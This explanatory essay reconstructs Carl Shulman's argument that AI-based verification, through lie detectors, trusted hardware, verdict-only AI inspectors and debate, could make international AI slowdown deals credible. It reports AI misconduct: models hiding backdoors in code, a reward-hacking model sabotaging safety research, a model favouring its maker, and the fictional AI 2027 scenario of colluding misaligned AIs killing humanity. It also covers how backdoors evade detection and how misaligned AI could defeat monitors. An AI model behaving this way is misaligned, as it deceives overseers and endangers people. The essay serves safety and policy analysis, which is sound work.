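# Carl Shulman's argument that AI verification could make international AI deals credible

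## What did Shulman argue, and what problem was the argument meant to solve?

Carl Shulman researches the long-run consequences of artificial intelligence (AI). When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in June 2023 for the podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, one of the biggest funders of work on AI risk, and a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

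Since 2009 Shulman has written and spoken about whether rival states could agree to slow the most dangerous stage of AI development. His argument, spread across this work, is that all of them would gain from such an agreement, and that AI that outsiders can examine and trust might help the states believe each other's promises.

The intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress that begins when AI automates the research that improves AI. Shulman explained the mechanism to Patel with figures from the chip industry. Over the period he cited, computing per dollar rose about a millionfold, or some twenty doublings, while the workforce behind that progress grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of the workforce therefore yielded between four and five doublings of computing per dollar. If AI systems do the work, twice as much computing means roughly twice as many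 workers, so each round of improvement supplies more than enough workers for the next, which arrives sooner.

Shulman expected software to lead the process, because a better algorithm can run immediately on every chip already in use, while a better chip design helps only with chips made later. He expected the process to start when AI raises researchers' productivity by 50 or 100 per cent, which doesn't require AI that matches people at everything. He allowed that some other scarce input could slow it later.

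### Why powers that want to go slowly might race anyway

A state that came through this stage first might dominate all the others. In an extended abstract of April 2011, Shulman and Armstrong pointed out that a rival only months behind could be many technological generations behind in its weapons. Such a gap might let the leader safely disarm even a nuclear-armed opponent. They gave as much attention to accidents. Misaligned AI, whose aims its makers did not intend and would reject, could behave well while it was weak and being tested, then do great harm once it was powerful. They thought patient, centralised work would very probably avoid this. But each competitor has a reason to run risks that nobody would choose for the world as a whole, because the winner would get the gains from being first while an accident would threaten everybody.

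Shulman argued for delay in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, his June 2023 conversation with Patel. If going slowly averted a 10% risk of catastrophe, he said, then taking one, two or three years over the transition instead of a few months would be clearly worthwhile. Rushing would make sense only if a government thought the delay would be worse than losing a tenth of everything at stake. (The 10% was an illustration. His own estimate of the chance of a forcible AI takeover was one in four or one in five, depending on the day.) The only reason he saw to hurry was competition, but it is a powerful one, because a major power that sat out the expansion would be helpless against one that had gone through it. A government that expects its rivals to cheat will therefore not slow down, however much it fears the technology.

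In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) examined a similar puzzle about why rational states ever fight, when war is costly and, under very broad conditions, some settlement exists that both sides would prefer. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* illustrates the point with two invented countries. Strongland has an 80% chance of beating Weakville, so a split of roughly 80 to 20 would spare them both the destruction. Suppose fighting would cost each side a tenth of the prize. Strongland could then expect 70% of the prize from a war and Weakville 10%, so both would prefer any division that gives Strongland between 70% and 90% to fighting.

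Fearon found two main obstacles that could keep rational leaders from such a bargain. The first is private information. States know things about their own strength and resolve that others do not, and they have an incentive to misrepresent them. One of his examples is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5. Many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, and the historian Ian Nish, whom Fearon cites, suggested that the Japanese army's policy of concealment may have been the cause. The second obstacle is the inability to make a credible commitment, a promise that others have good reason to believe will be kept. Even when both sides know all the facts, a state may have no way to bind itself to a bargain that it will later have reason to break.

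Both obstacles also apply to a slowdown in AI. One government cannot tell whether another has a secret project, or whether the other's warnings of danger are sincere or meant to hold rivals back. A government that stops today may also have strong reason to restart once a decisive lead is within reach. Verification, which means checking whether a party is keeping its agreement, most directly addresses the information problem. It helps with the commitment problem only to the extent that early detection removes the benefit of cheating, which depends on enforcement.

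How much verification can achieve also depends on how serious the parties think the danger is. Shulman told Patel that the distrustful powers were caught in a "foolish prisoner's dilemma", a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does. That description would be too pessimistic if both governments were convinced that a race would probably end with AI overthrowing them. Neither would then want to race against a rival that was holding back, so they would need only assurance that the other was doing so. If they thought the risk was small, they would still be tempted to try to win, and proof that the rival was complying could even make cheating look safer.

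### What Shulman said, from 2009 to 2024

Shulman wrote about the problem before he proposed AI verification as a remedy. Several writers had called for regulation to slow AI down, and proponents of the "Singularity", another name for the intelligence explosion, had replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such regulation, sometimes citing failures to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman, 2009) took up this dispute and set out considerations that distinguish AI from the nuclear case. Its abstract does not suggest that AI might do the verification.

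Shulman and Armstrong's 2011 abstract contains an earlier version of that idea and compares AI with nuclear weapons more closely. They argued that states have more to gain from a treaty on AI, because nuclear deterrence is fairly stable and one more nuclear power is not an overwhelming threat, whereas a single intelligence explosion anywhere puts every state at risk. But they also argued that an AI treaty would be harder to verify. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, specialised equipment, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspection would take "incredibly intrusive monitoring of scientific personnel and computers" throughout every member's territory. An AI treaty would also be harder to enforce, since a covert intelligence explosion could leave the violator strong enough to withstand sanctions.

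They then added that these difficulties "might also become tractable thanks to early AI systems". They suggested that if early systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use them to enforce safety rules on everyone else, and so gain a chance to "go slow" on later steps. This is quite different from mutual inspection, because the winner could compel obedience and nobody would have to believe a rival's promise.

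Later work has complicated the comparison with nuclear arms. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reviewed half a century of inspections under three types of treaty. For each type, it found no known major failure in the strongest widely used system, although weaker earlier systems had failed significantly. It was cautiously optimistic about AI agreements, at least for development that uses very large amounts of computing. That condition matters because big computing sites are much easier to find than a few researchers with ordinary machines.

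*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is more reserved. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, inspectors could measure neutron signatures to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. The paper argues that there is no comparable instrument for detecting harm from AI in advance, and that methods for reading a network's internal workings do not yet yield conclusive evidence that experts everywhere would accept. The 2011 claim therefore looks too pessimistic about finding the computers, but its pessimism about judging what the AI on them will do still looks about right.

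In between, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) published *Racing to the precipice*, a formal model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each with an incentive to skimp on safety to finish first. More teams and more enmity between them can raise the danger and, more surprisingly, so can more information. The model describes a race without an agreement, so it isn't evidence against verification itself, but it suggests that openness without restraint could increase the danger.

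In the two podcast episodes of June 2023, Shulman stated most of the premises of his later argument but did not yet combine them. Patel asked whether progress in AI might give states a way to verify each other's intentions or capabilities. Shulman replied that there were a number of ways that could happen, but he did not list them. Instead, he said that in the scenario they were discussing, hostile AI had already subverted all the systems people would be relying on.

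When Patel came back to the subject, Shulman mostly treated AI as a source of evidence. If researchers could read a model's thoughts and show that it was planning a takeover, governments could coordinate around that fact. Each would fear the danger more and have better reason to think the other feared it too, since "you can see the objective situation in which they're deciding." He thought research on AI lie detectors, which read a model's internal workings to tell whether it believes what it says, was feasible and could help produce such evidence. He added that extra time would let states set up "mutual transparency" and a repeated game of tit for tat, in which each side watches the other take the agreed measures. Towards the end, he named "verifiability for international agreements" among the things the world should prepare. He did not say which AI would do the checking, what it would have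 access to, or who would vouch for it.

The interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours came a year later. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) describes the pressure on states, since a country that delays could face rivals whose economies have grown to ten, a hundred and then a thousand times the size of its own. The second part, released in July, states the missing premise most clearly. While discussing deals between businesses or countries, Shulman said that "AI has the potential to be more transparent than humans", so that people can understand what it is doing and "verify it to one another". He later said that the ability of different parties to trust that an AI is honest could be a critical "linchpin".

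The host, Rob Wiblin, raised the case of the United States and China, asking how two hostile governments could come to rely on the same model. Shulman thought this would be fairly easy in a technologically mature world, where each side could train its own AI from textbook knowledge. He expected more difficulty earlier, when one side is ahead. The two sides might be negotiating safety standards for further development and a share of the proceeds, but the laggard would have little ability to assess the leader's AI. The leader might refuse to hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it, because much of its bargaining power comes from them. Even if the leader did hand them over, the model might contain a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only on a secret signal. Shulman called for research on backdoors and suggested that a weaker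 but trusted model might be used to cross-examine a stronger one.

### The argument in one place

No single source contains the whole argument. The following is a reconstruction from the sources above, and the wording is not Shulman's.

1. An intelligence explosion could squeeze years of technological change into months, with a serious risk that misaligned AI takes control.
2. Every major power would do better if all of them went through that period slowly than if all of them raced.
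3. A power that slows down alone may find itself at a rival's mercy, so none will slow down without good reason to believe that the others are doing the same.
4. Governments cannot at present see enough of each other's AI work, or of each other's intentions, to have that reason.
5. People can examine an AI system more thoroughly than they can examine a human official, and can show one another what they find.
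6. Rival powers could therefore come to trust the same AI system, or each other's systems, to report honestly on whether the parties are keeping an agreement.
7. Honest reports of that kind would give each power good reason to believe that the others were keeping their promises.

Conclusion: AI could make credible an agreement to go slowly which the powers want but could not otherwise rely on.

The first three premises are the best documented, and Shulman has held versions of them since at least 2011. The fifth comes almost directly from the 2024 interview. The sixth goes furthest beyond what he said, because his exchange with Wiblin mainly concerns a model that *advises* both governments and helps them find better deals. An inspector needs access to the facts as well as honesty, while an adviser can often do without that access. The seventh assumes that a report of cheating would arrive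 in time for the others to act on it.

### The outcomes Shulman prefers

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the best situation might be an international deal to regulate the pace of progress around the time when AI fully automates AI research. Second best might be a race between large international blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety instead of two. The worst might be a very close race between companies. He had told Patel the year before that a country one or two years ahead can put off the most dangerous steps, but that it loses this slack as others catch up.

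Companies come last because of their incentives. When several firms are within months of each other, each can reason that if it holds back, an equally reckless competitor will take the same gamble and collect the profit, while the harm falls on the whole world. Shulman therefore wanted to move the problem from many profit-seeking companies to a few governments and large coalitions, which can set common safety rules. His example was a regime across the United States and its allies that would bar companies from exceeding earlier training runs by more than a certain size without a government safety inspection. He warned that governments might also judge badly, because officials who cared only about outpacing a foreign rival might choose to listen to the scientists who play down the danger. Moving the problem to governments also leaves in place the race between states, which an international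 agreement would have to stop.

The same concern with timing explains why Shulman did not sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, although he supported the later statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He told 80,000 Hours that a pause is most useful when AI is powerful and progress is fastest, and that clear evidence of such capabilities would also strengthen the political will to act. He argued that a voluntary pause in 2023 would have given influence to the companies and countries least worried about the risk. It could also have made the later race closer, because the letter covered the training of large models but not the expansion of chip factories and server farms. He preferred measures such as the US executive order that required developers to report on powerful new models, which let a government watch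 for danger and keep the option of a later pause. He said a binding international agreement backed by all the great powers seemed "much more suitable".

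## How could AI make a rival's promise checkable?

A government that doubts a rival's promise to slow down could use AI to check four different things:

- **The danger itself.** Experiments could show whether advanced models would seize power if they had the chance.
- **The rival's AI systems.** Audits could show whether those systems would obey the terms of an agreement.
- **The rival's conduct.** An AI inspector could read secret records and report only whether the rival had kept the rules.
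- **The value of the deal.** A government's own AI could advise it on the terms and on what the rival is likely to do.

Shulman discussed the danger and the value of the deal directly. He also discussed audits of AI systems at length, though mostly as protection against AI takeovers and coups. The idea of the inspector comes from other work, combining a finding about arms control from political science with a proposal from computer security. It fills a gap, because proof that AI is dangerous doesn't show that a rival has stopped building it.

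### Showing every government the same danger

Shulman told Patel that evidence that a model was planning a takeover would make each government want restraint more and be more confident that the others wanted it too. Patel added that a government with such evidence would have little reason to dismiss a rival's alarm as a bluff.

The experiment is hard to run because a misaligned model may behave well until it has a real chance to take control, and nobody can safely give it one. Shulman suggested a smaller version, in which the model can seize the channel that delivers its reward during training but cannot take over the world.

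Shulman also suggested deceiving the model. A model waiting for a chance to misbehave needs some way to tell a real chance from a test, such as checking whether the information it receives is consistent. If researchers can find how the network represents the conclusion that these checks have passed, they can trigger that representation artificially and watch what the model does. He called this relaxed adversarial training. He thought researchers could also train the model to propose such experiments by rewarding it for the ones that exposed bad behaviour.

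Other governments could repeat such an experiment on their own models, if those were capable enough, rather than trust someone else's result. Agreement might still come slowly. Shulman compared this to climate change, where overwhelming evidence eventually persuaded most people but action still fell short, partly because some had political or financial reasons to ignore the evidence.

He also expected the effect to fade. As safety work improved, tests would reveal bad behaviour less often, and people tend to round a risk of 1% or 0.1% down to zero. An agreement is harder to sustain if one party habitually goes ahead once the risk falls below its own threshold.

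### Auditing a rival's AI systems

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that if several states developed an AI under a treaty, each would want to be sure that the AI would respect the agreed terms and not betray the project for one member's benefit. Auditors could also examine each country's own AI systems, for instance to see whether those systems would refuse to help with a banned project.

Watching how a model behaves is not enough, because it may behave differently when it thinks nobody is looking. An AI lie detector would look inside it instead. The method that Shulman outlined to Patel, with a stress test from the second episode, goes roughly as follows:

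1. Researchers choose claims whose truth they know or will later learn, such as whether a company went on to fail or whether a program contains a backdoor.
2. They train a model to persuade an audience, which may be a person or another model, that a claim is true or that it is false. In the backdoor case, they reward the model for slipping a flawed program through and penalise it for getting caught.
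3. They continue until the model is doing its best. Training adjusts the weights in whatever direction earns more reward, so any easy improvement in the deception should already have happened.
4. They collect many examples of honest and dishonest argument, and look for patterns in the model's internal activity that separate the two.
5. They attack the detector. They train a model to say that the sky is green while the detector is watching, and see whether it eventually gets away with it.

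The last step is useful even when the detector fails. A government would learn that it could not rely on its detectors against a hostile AI, and it could hold back development while researchers looked for better ones.

Shulman was fairly optimistic because nothing in ordinary training pushes a network to hide its workings, just as human brains did not evolve to defeat a very good brain scanner. Patel objected that a single artificial neuron usually helps represent several things. Shulman agreed that nobody would find one neuron that fires whenever the model deceives, but he thought that experiments with known answers would show which methods worked.

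Patel also asked whether a person who got a shock each time a polygraph caught a lie would become a better liar. Shulman answered that polygraphs measure bodily signs that people can learn to control. That answers only part of the objection. A model trained against a detector might learn to evade it too, so Shulman's stress test is needed. Auditors would also be prudent to keep some detectors out of training.

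The evidence Shulman cited was early. He mentioned work by Collin Burns, who had found features inside a neural network that correlate with whether a statement is true, without first labelling the statements as true or false. In the later interview he described a test by Redwood Research, an AI safety group, in which GPT-4 tried to hide backdoors in its solutions to programming problems while the researchers tested procedures for keeping them out. He said the researchers had made some progress but had not fully succeeded.

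A treaty would require more of a detector than either experiment did. A model may contain information about whether a program has a backdoor, but whether the model will obey an agreement in a future crisis may not be settled yet, even inside the model.

A model can also change after the audit. Shulman told Patel about someone who had reversed a GPT model's political leanings with a little extra training. A government could therefore pass an inspection and retrain its system the next day. Shulman raised a similar problem about automated armies, saying that an AI that refuses illegal orders is no use if it will let someone illegally reprogram it.

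Auditors would therefore need to know which model is running as well as how it behaves. A trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that outside software cannot read or alter, may help show which model is running. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes how such hardware identifies the program it is running. The checker sends a new random number. The hardware computes a short fingerprint of the program, then signs the fingerprint and the number with a secret key. The signature shows that the expected program is running on genuine hardware, and the random number shows that the reply is new. This check does not reveal what is running on other machines.

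### Why states refuse inspection

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why states seldom agree to limit their weapons when both sides would save money by doing so. They argue that a state can prove its compliance by giving inspectors enough access, so fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain why agreements are rare. But inspectors also learn other things from that access. For example, a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how best to attack it.

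In their formal model, one state might secretly arm and another monitors it. When monitoring reveals nothing else of military value, the monitored state can be persuaded to keep the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the two sides' combined gain from the deal compared with its collapse, so it is the most the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. W is what the monitored state could expect from a conflict once it had armed, V is what it would get if the deal collapsed, and k is the cost of arming. The factor δ, which is less than 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance that a cheater loses it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating minus its cost.

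Better monitoring raises τ, so there is a minimum level of transparency below which a state gains by cheating. There is also a maximum, above which the monitoring state learns so much that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no inspection scheme will satisfy both sides. If inspection revealed nothing that could shift the military balance, there would be no maximum, and Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible without perfect monitoring.

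They use Iraq to illustrate the problem. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. To confirm that the programmes were over, inspectors had to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden the weapons work. That office also protected Saddam's life while the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had already infiltrated inspection teams.

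The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles ended better. The United States first demanded inspections at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. Its negotiators later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that would identify banned missiles without revealing the technical details of permitted ones.

AI projects involve many secrets, including model weights, training methods and military uses. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply Coe and Vaynman's argument to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. They suggest that states could limit what inspectors learn by training such systems away from the sites where their armed forces run AI. That would help protect military secrets but would do little to protect training methods, which are among the things inspectors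 would most need to see.

### An inspector that reports only a verdict

Coe and Vaynman suggest using a third party that has all the access it needs but reveals only whether the state is complying. This would remove the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to believe that the third party was competent and impartial, and a human inspector would still remember what they saw.

An AI inspector could be built to keep no memory of what it inspects. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using AI models as go-betweens for parties that will not show each other their data. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data safely, and the company wants to protect its business secrets. They agree on a model, the exact question and the permitted answers. The model then examines the company's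 code and database, and can output only "YES" or "NO".

A treaty inspector could work in the same way. Two governments might agree on the question "Do these records show a training run above the permitted size?" and let the model read files that neither would show the other. Cryptographic methods can already compute a joint answer from private data, but they need a precisely defined calculation, and a judgement about thousands of pages of research notes would be hard to define that precisely.

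Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions for trusting such a model:

- It must keep no memory of what it reads.
- Information must enter and leave only by routes that the parties have agreed on and can check.
- The model must be honest and capable enough for the task.

The paper describes a hypothetical model built into its own chip, which the parties could X-ray and compare with the blueprints. They could put the chip inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and cut the power after each use to wipe its memory. The paper acknowledges that current technology only partly meets its conditions, and that the guarantees would be weaker than cryptographic proofs.

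Even one-word answers can reveal a lot if there are enough of them. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can single out one possibility among about a million. The governments would therefore have to agree on the questions beforehand and limit how often anyone could ask them.

The inspector must also give the right answer. Shumailov and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check 1,000 proposed solutions to a colouring puzzle, in which linked points must have different colours. When the model approved a solution, it was right 83% of the time, but it approved only 14% of the correct ones. A treaty inspector with that record would fail to clear about six in seven compliant states. The model was a small one from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to current models. They also noticed that the model was better at writing a program to check solutions than at checking them itself. An inspector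 might likewise leave exact calculations to ordinary software and use its own judgement for the documents.

Shumailov and colleagues mainly described a concept, and Duddu and He have since built a working prototype. They found that protected hardware is not enough, because a model running on it can still reveal secrets in its answers. So they trained the model to resist attempts to make it repeat private text, and added a monitor that rewrites any answer containing sensitive information. They tested the prototype on answering questions about a private document, finding what several private lists have in common, and searching a private database. They report that leakage was negligible and that the model's performance on other work fell by less than six percentage points.

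The design assumes that everyone trusts the hardware's manufacturer, and it does not address attacks that infer secrets from signs such as a chip's timing or power use. Rival intelligence services would try such attacks.

Two problems would remain even with perfect hardware. Protected hardware can prove which program is running only if the parties know the program's code and weights, but a state that knows the AI inspector's weights can test records on its own copy until it finds some that fool the inspector. The inspector also judges only the files it receives, so a government could submit honest records from its declared laboratories and leave out a secret one. Someone would still have to find the secret laboratory's computers by other means.

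### How likely must detection be?

A small example, with invented numbers, shows how good the inspector would have to be. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side. A violation is worth 16 to the violator if nobody detects it and 2 if somebody does. If q is the chance of detection, keeping the deal pays when

10 ≥ 16(1 − q) + 2q

This means q must be at least 6/14, or about 0.43, so an inspector could miss more than half of all violations and still be good enough.

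The required chance of detection depends heavily on how much a government could gain from an undetected violation. If the violation brought a decisive lead worth 50, the chance of detection would have to be at least 0.83. Evidence that racing is dangerous can make up for weak inspection by reducing this gain. If experiments convinced both governments that racing was more dangerous than they had thought, the gain might fall from 16 to 12, and the required chance of detection to 0.2.

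Katzke and Futerman think the danger is great enough to remove any temptation to race while a rival holds back. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and its rival gets nothing. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same.

False alarms raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. In the original example, if a state wrongly accused of cheating also ends up with 2, and this happens to one in ten compliant states, honesty is worth only 9.2 on average and the required chance of detection rises from 0.43 to 0.49. If it happens to half of them, the required chance is 0.71. An inspector that catches more cheats can therefore do less to support a deal if it also wrongly accuses more compliant states.

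### Advice on whether to accept the deal

Shulman expected honest AI advisers to do well at tasks such as working out the intentions of other states and leaders and finding agreements between countries. The leaders of the United States or China could use systems that their own allies had built or audited, so the two sides would not need to share a model.

Shulman thought separate AI advisers might still reach the same conclusions. People in different countries could each train a model to predict events accurately, then use the same methods to read what it represents as true from its internal workings. He expected these models to agree, much as scientists of different religions agree about when the dinosaurs lived. If advisers in Washington and Beijing independently judged that a deal would leave both countries safer, each government would have some reason to expect the other to see the deal's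 value too.

AI advice would probably be least reliable about whether a particular rival intends to cheat. Shulman pointed out that a model can learn from the separate lives of millions of people but from only one world history, which has few independent examples of large events such as recessions. Treaties to slow an intelligence explosion have no precedents, and a government planning to break one would try to mislead other countries' advisers.

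An honest adviser would sometimes favour breaking the agreement. If the chance of detection in the example above were really 0.3, cheating would be worth 11.8 on average and compliance only 10, so the adviser would tell a leader who asked that cheating was worth more.

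## Why would a rival trust the AI that does the checking?

Governments would use AI verification because they distrust each other, but one of them, or a company on its territory, would probably have built the AI. Rivals who doubt that government's word would have the same reason to doubt the AI.

The verifying AI could fail in two ways. Its builder might have given it a secret loyalty, so that it reports honestly until a false report would be especially useful to the builder. Or it might be misaligned and serve neither government. The builder would gain by hiding a secret loyalty, but misalignment endangers the builder too, so both governments would have reason to look for it together.

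Misalignment could defeat AI verification. Shulman discussed with Patel a takeover scenario in which "all the AIs in the world have been subverted" and the AI has hacked the computers it runs on. Lie detectors are programs on those same computers, so the AI could make them give reassuring results.

A milder failure has already occurred in a test. The AI researcher Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours about a model that Anthropic's training had taught to cheat on coding tasks. The cheating led to broader misalignment, and when the company had the model help with real safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

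### A treaty AI that serves neither side

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in 2025, describes two governments that take sensible precautions and still end up with a misaligned treaty AI. In the ending where the race continues, the leading American and Chinese systems are both misaligned by 2028. Their aims differ, but they secretly agree to support each other against humans. In 2029, after a huge arms build-up, they propose that a single successor, Consensus-1, replace them both.

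The two nations' AIs together design Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish, and the United States installs it on its chips under international monitoring. But both AIs are misaligned, and Consensus-1 is actually a compromise between their own aims. With no rival left to restrain it, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

Joint design is a reasonable precaution against a secret loyalty, since each side can watch for the other's tricks. It did not help here because the designers were misaligned.

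The scenario also explains why such a treaty might work if researchers had already learned to align very capable AI. The two countries would replace their old systems at the same pace. A country that broke the deal when the replacement was 30% complete would have to fight the treaty-bound 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. Later, the new AI would find hidden data centres in both countries. The governments would then no longer need to trust each other, though they would still need to trust the AI.

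### When one side is ahead

The hard case is still when the leader will not share its weights, because the laggard can then only send questions to a model that the leader controls.

A rival might not be able to trust the AI even if it had the weights. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that Russia or China could search Windows for hidden flaws and stop buying it if they found one, but could not be sure of finding them all. He thought the same might be true of AI. He also thought governments had their own reasons to worry, since a contractor that supplied AI to the US military might keep a code word that made the military's systems obey the contractor.

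How sure would the laggard have to be? The example in the previous section made mutual restraint worth 10 to each side. Suppose that an open race is worth 3 to the laggard, and that keeping the deal while the leader secretly cheats is worth −20. Suppose also that a sound verifying AI ensures compliance, while an unsound one lets the leader cheat. If s is the chance that the AI is sound, joining pays when

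10s − 20(1 − s) ≥ 3

This means s must be at least 23/30, or about 0.77. A laggard that puts s at 0.7 should refuse, even though it would much prefer an honest deal to a race. The threshold falls to 0.5 if the laggard values racing at −5, and rises to about 0.94 if it values being cheated at −100 instead of −20.

Tests can raise s, the laggard's probability that the AI is sound. Suppose s starts at 0.6 and the laggard has a test that flags an unsound AI half the time and never flags a sound one. One clean result raises s to 0.75, and a second, independent one raises it to 0.86, which is enough for the laggard to join the deal. But if the leader has hidden a backdoor so well that the AI would pass whether or not it was sound, s stays at 0.6 however many tests the laggard runs.

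### Backdoors that no test can find

Such backdoors are possible in at least some models. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Whoever holds the secret key to one of their backdoors can change almost any input very slightly and get the answer they want. How well the backdoor is hidden depends on what the inspector can see:

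- **Questions only.** A builder can plant a backdoor in any classifier. Without the key, nobody with realistic computing power can find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist.
- **Weights and training data.** The proof covers only two fairly simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and random networks with one hidden layer. It assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether builders could do the same with other popular training methods.

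The more general result therefore applies to a laggard that can only ask questions. An inspector that answers only yes or no is a kind of classifier, and the leader would prepare the records it reads. The leader might be able to set off the backdoor by altering a few digits in them.

The theorem means that a clean test record cannot by itself rule out a secret loyalty. It does not show that such backdoors are common, or that a large language model could hide one from someone who has its weights.

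### Comparing separately built models

Shulman's simplest proposal was for each country to train its own model and see whether the models give the same answers. A government that trained its own model has no reason to fear a foreign backdoor in it, unless it used foreign code or data.

Comparing answers from different companies' models can also expose a bias in one of them. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes a test in which Evans's research team asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, but not when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. Another company's model might not have shown the same bias.

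*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to mixing models. It reports an experiment in which panels of AI judges read a debate about a little-known scientific or technological development and then discussed it among themselves. The researchers had instructed about half the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges that used models from three companies and had different personas. In panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%, a drop that could be due to chance. Copies tended to follow the majority whether or not it was right.

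Matching answers from two models are weaker evidence if the models learned from the same text or from each other's output. They are no evidence if the models collude, as they do in the scenario *AI 2027*. In the hard case, where one side's AI is behind, that side has no equally capable model to compare.

The lagging country's model may still be good enough to inspect records, which takes less ability than designing the next generation of AI. But the leader could use its stronger model to write false records that the weaker model would not detect.

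### Bringing both sides into the building and auditing

Shulman also wanted each faction to have people it trusts help create, train or audit the models. He pointed out that US election supervisors must include members of both parties, because supervisors from only one party would not reassure the other. Officials who cannot read a neural network themselves could then rely on engineers from their own side.

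Wiblin went further, suggesting that if both governments could inspect all the training data, they could each train the model from scratch and confirm that they got the same weights. Shulman thought this too optimistic. People have deliberately planted flaws in open-source programs, whose code anyone can read, and he doubted that even a record of every change and every team meeting would always be enough. He did think that each extra record made a cheat more likely to slip up.

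Recent evidence supports his caution. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Auditors can also miss sabotage in code. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) summarises a test on 11 sabotaged AI safety research projects. Given one sabotaged and one honest project, the best AI auditor would rate the sabotaged one as more suspicious about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People with AI help did slightly worse.

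Even if nobody tampered with the training data or code, the AI could still contain a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how a builder could hide one from inspectors with full access by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. A joint project would therefore have to generate those numbers by a procedure that neither side could rig. It could also require a cryptographic proof that the training ran as agreed, though producing one takes considerably more computation than the training itself.

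All this requires the leader to open its training process to the laggard, which it may resist as strongly as sharing the weights. The two governments might do better to build a less advanced AI inspector together, using methods that both already know. The leader would keep its lead, and neither side would have to accept a finished model from the other.

### Removing a loyalty without finding it

Auditors who cannot find a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Shulman suggested training the model further to stop hidden habits from controlling what it does, or taking a majority vote among several systems.

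Neither retraining a model nor having several models vote fully protects against backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that they could plant a backdoor in any classifier, and that these backdoors can survive ordinary further training. A vote among copies of one model also fails, because every copy has the same backdoor. A vote among models from different builders is safer, as long as no builder controls a majority.

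Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, found a more rigorous method that works in some cases. They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. One of their examples is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs:

1. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u.
2. The user asks the program for x + u and for y − u, then asks it to add the two results. The u cancels out, leaving x + y.
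3. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer.

The program never receives the original question, so an attacker gains little by corrupting the answer to it. The laggard could protect itself with this method just by asking the AI questions, so the leader could keep the AI's weights secret.

However, the method needs questions whose answers fit together in a known way, as sums do. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method of this kind can work without some assumption about the data. The 2024 proofs cover cases where the correct answers roughly follow certain mathematical patterns, such as a linear function or a polynomial, but the answers to questions like "Do these research notes conceal a banned project?" follow no known pattern of that sort.

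### Letting a weaker model question a stronger one

Shulman's last suggestion is meant for a laggard that may never trust the leader's AI. Checking an argument is often easier than finding one, so the laggard's weaker model could question the leader's stronger model and demand evidence that it can check for itself. Strict rules would help, such as announcing the design of each experiment in advance and filming the work. Shulman hoped that under such rules even a stronger model would fail if it tried to lie. He expected this to close part of the gap, perhaps on some critical questions.

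Much of the relevant research concerns debate, in which two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the text in question. The advantage was less reliable in other 2024 work, in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

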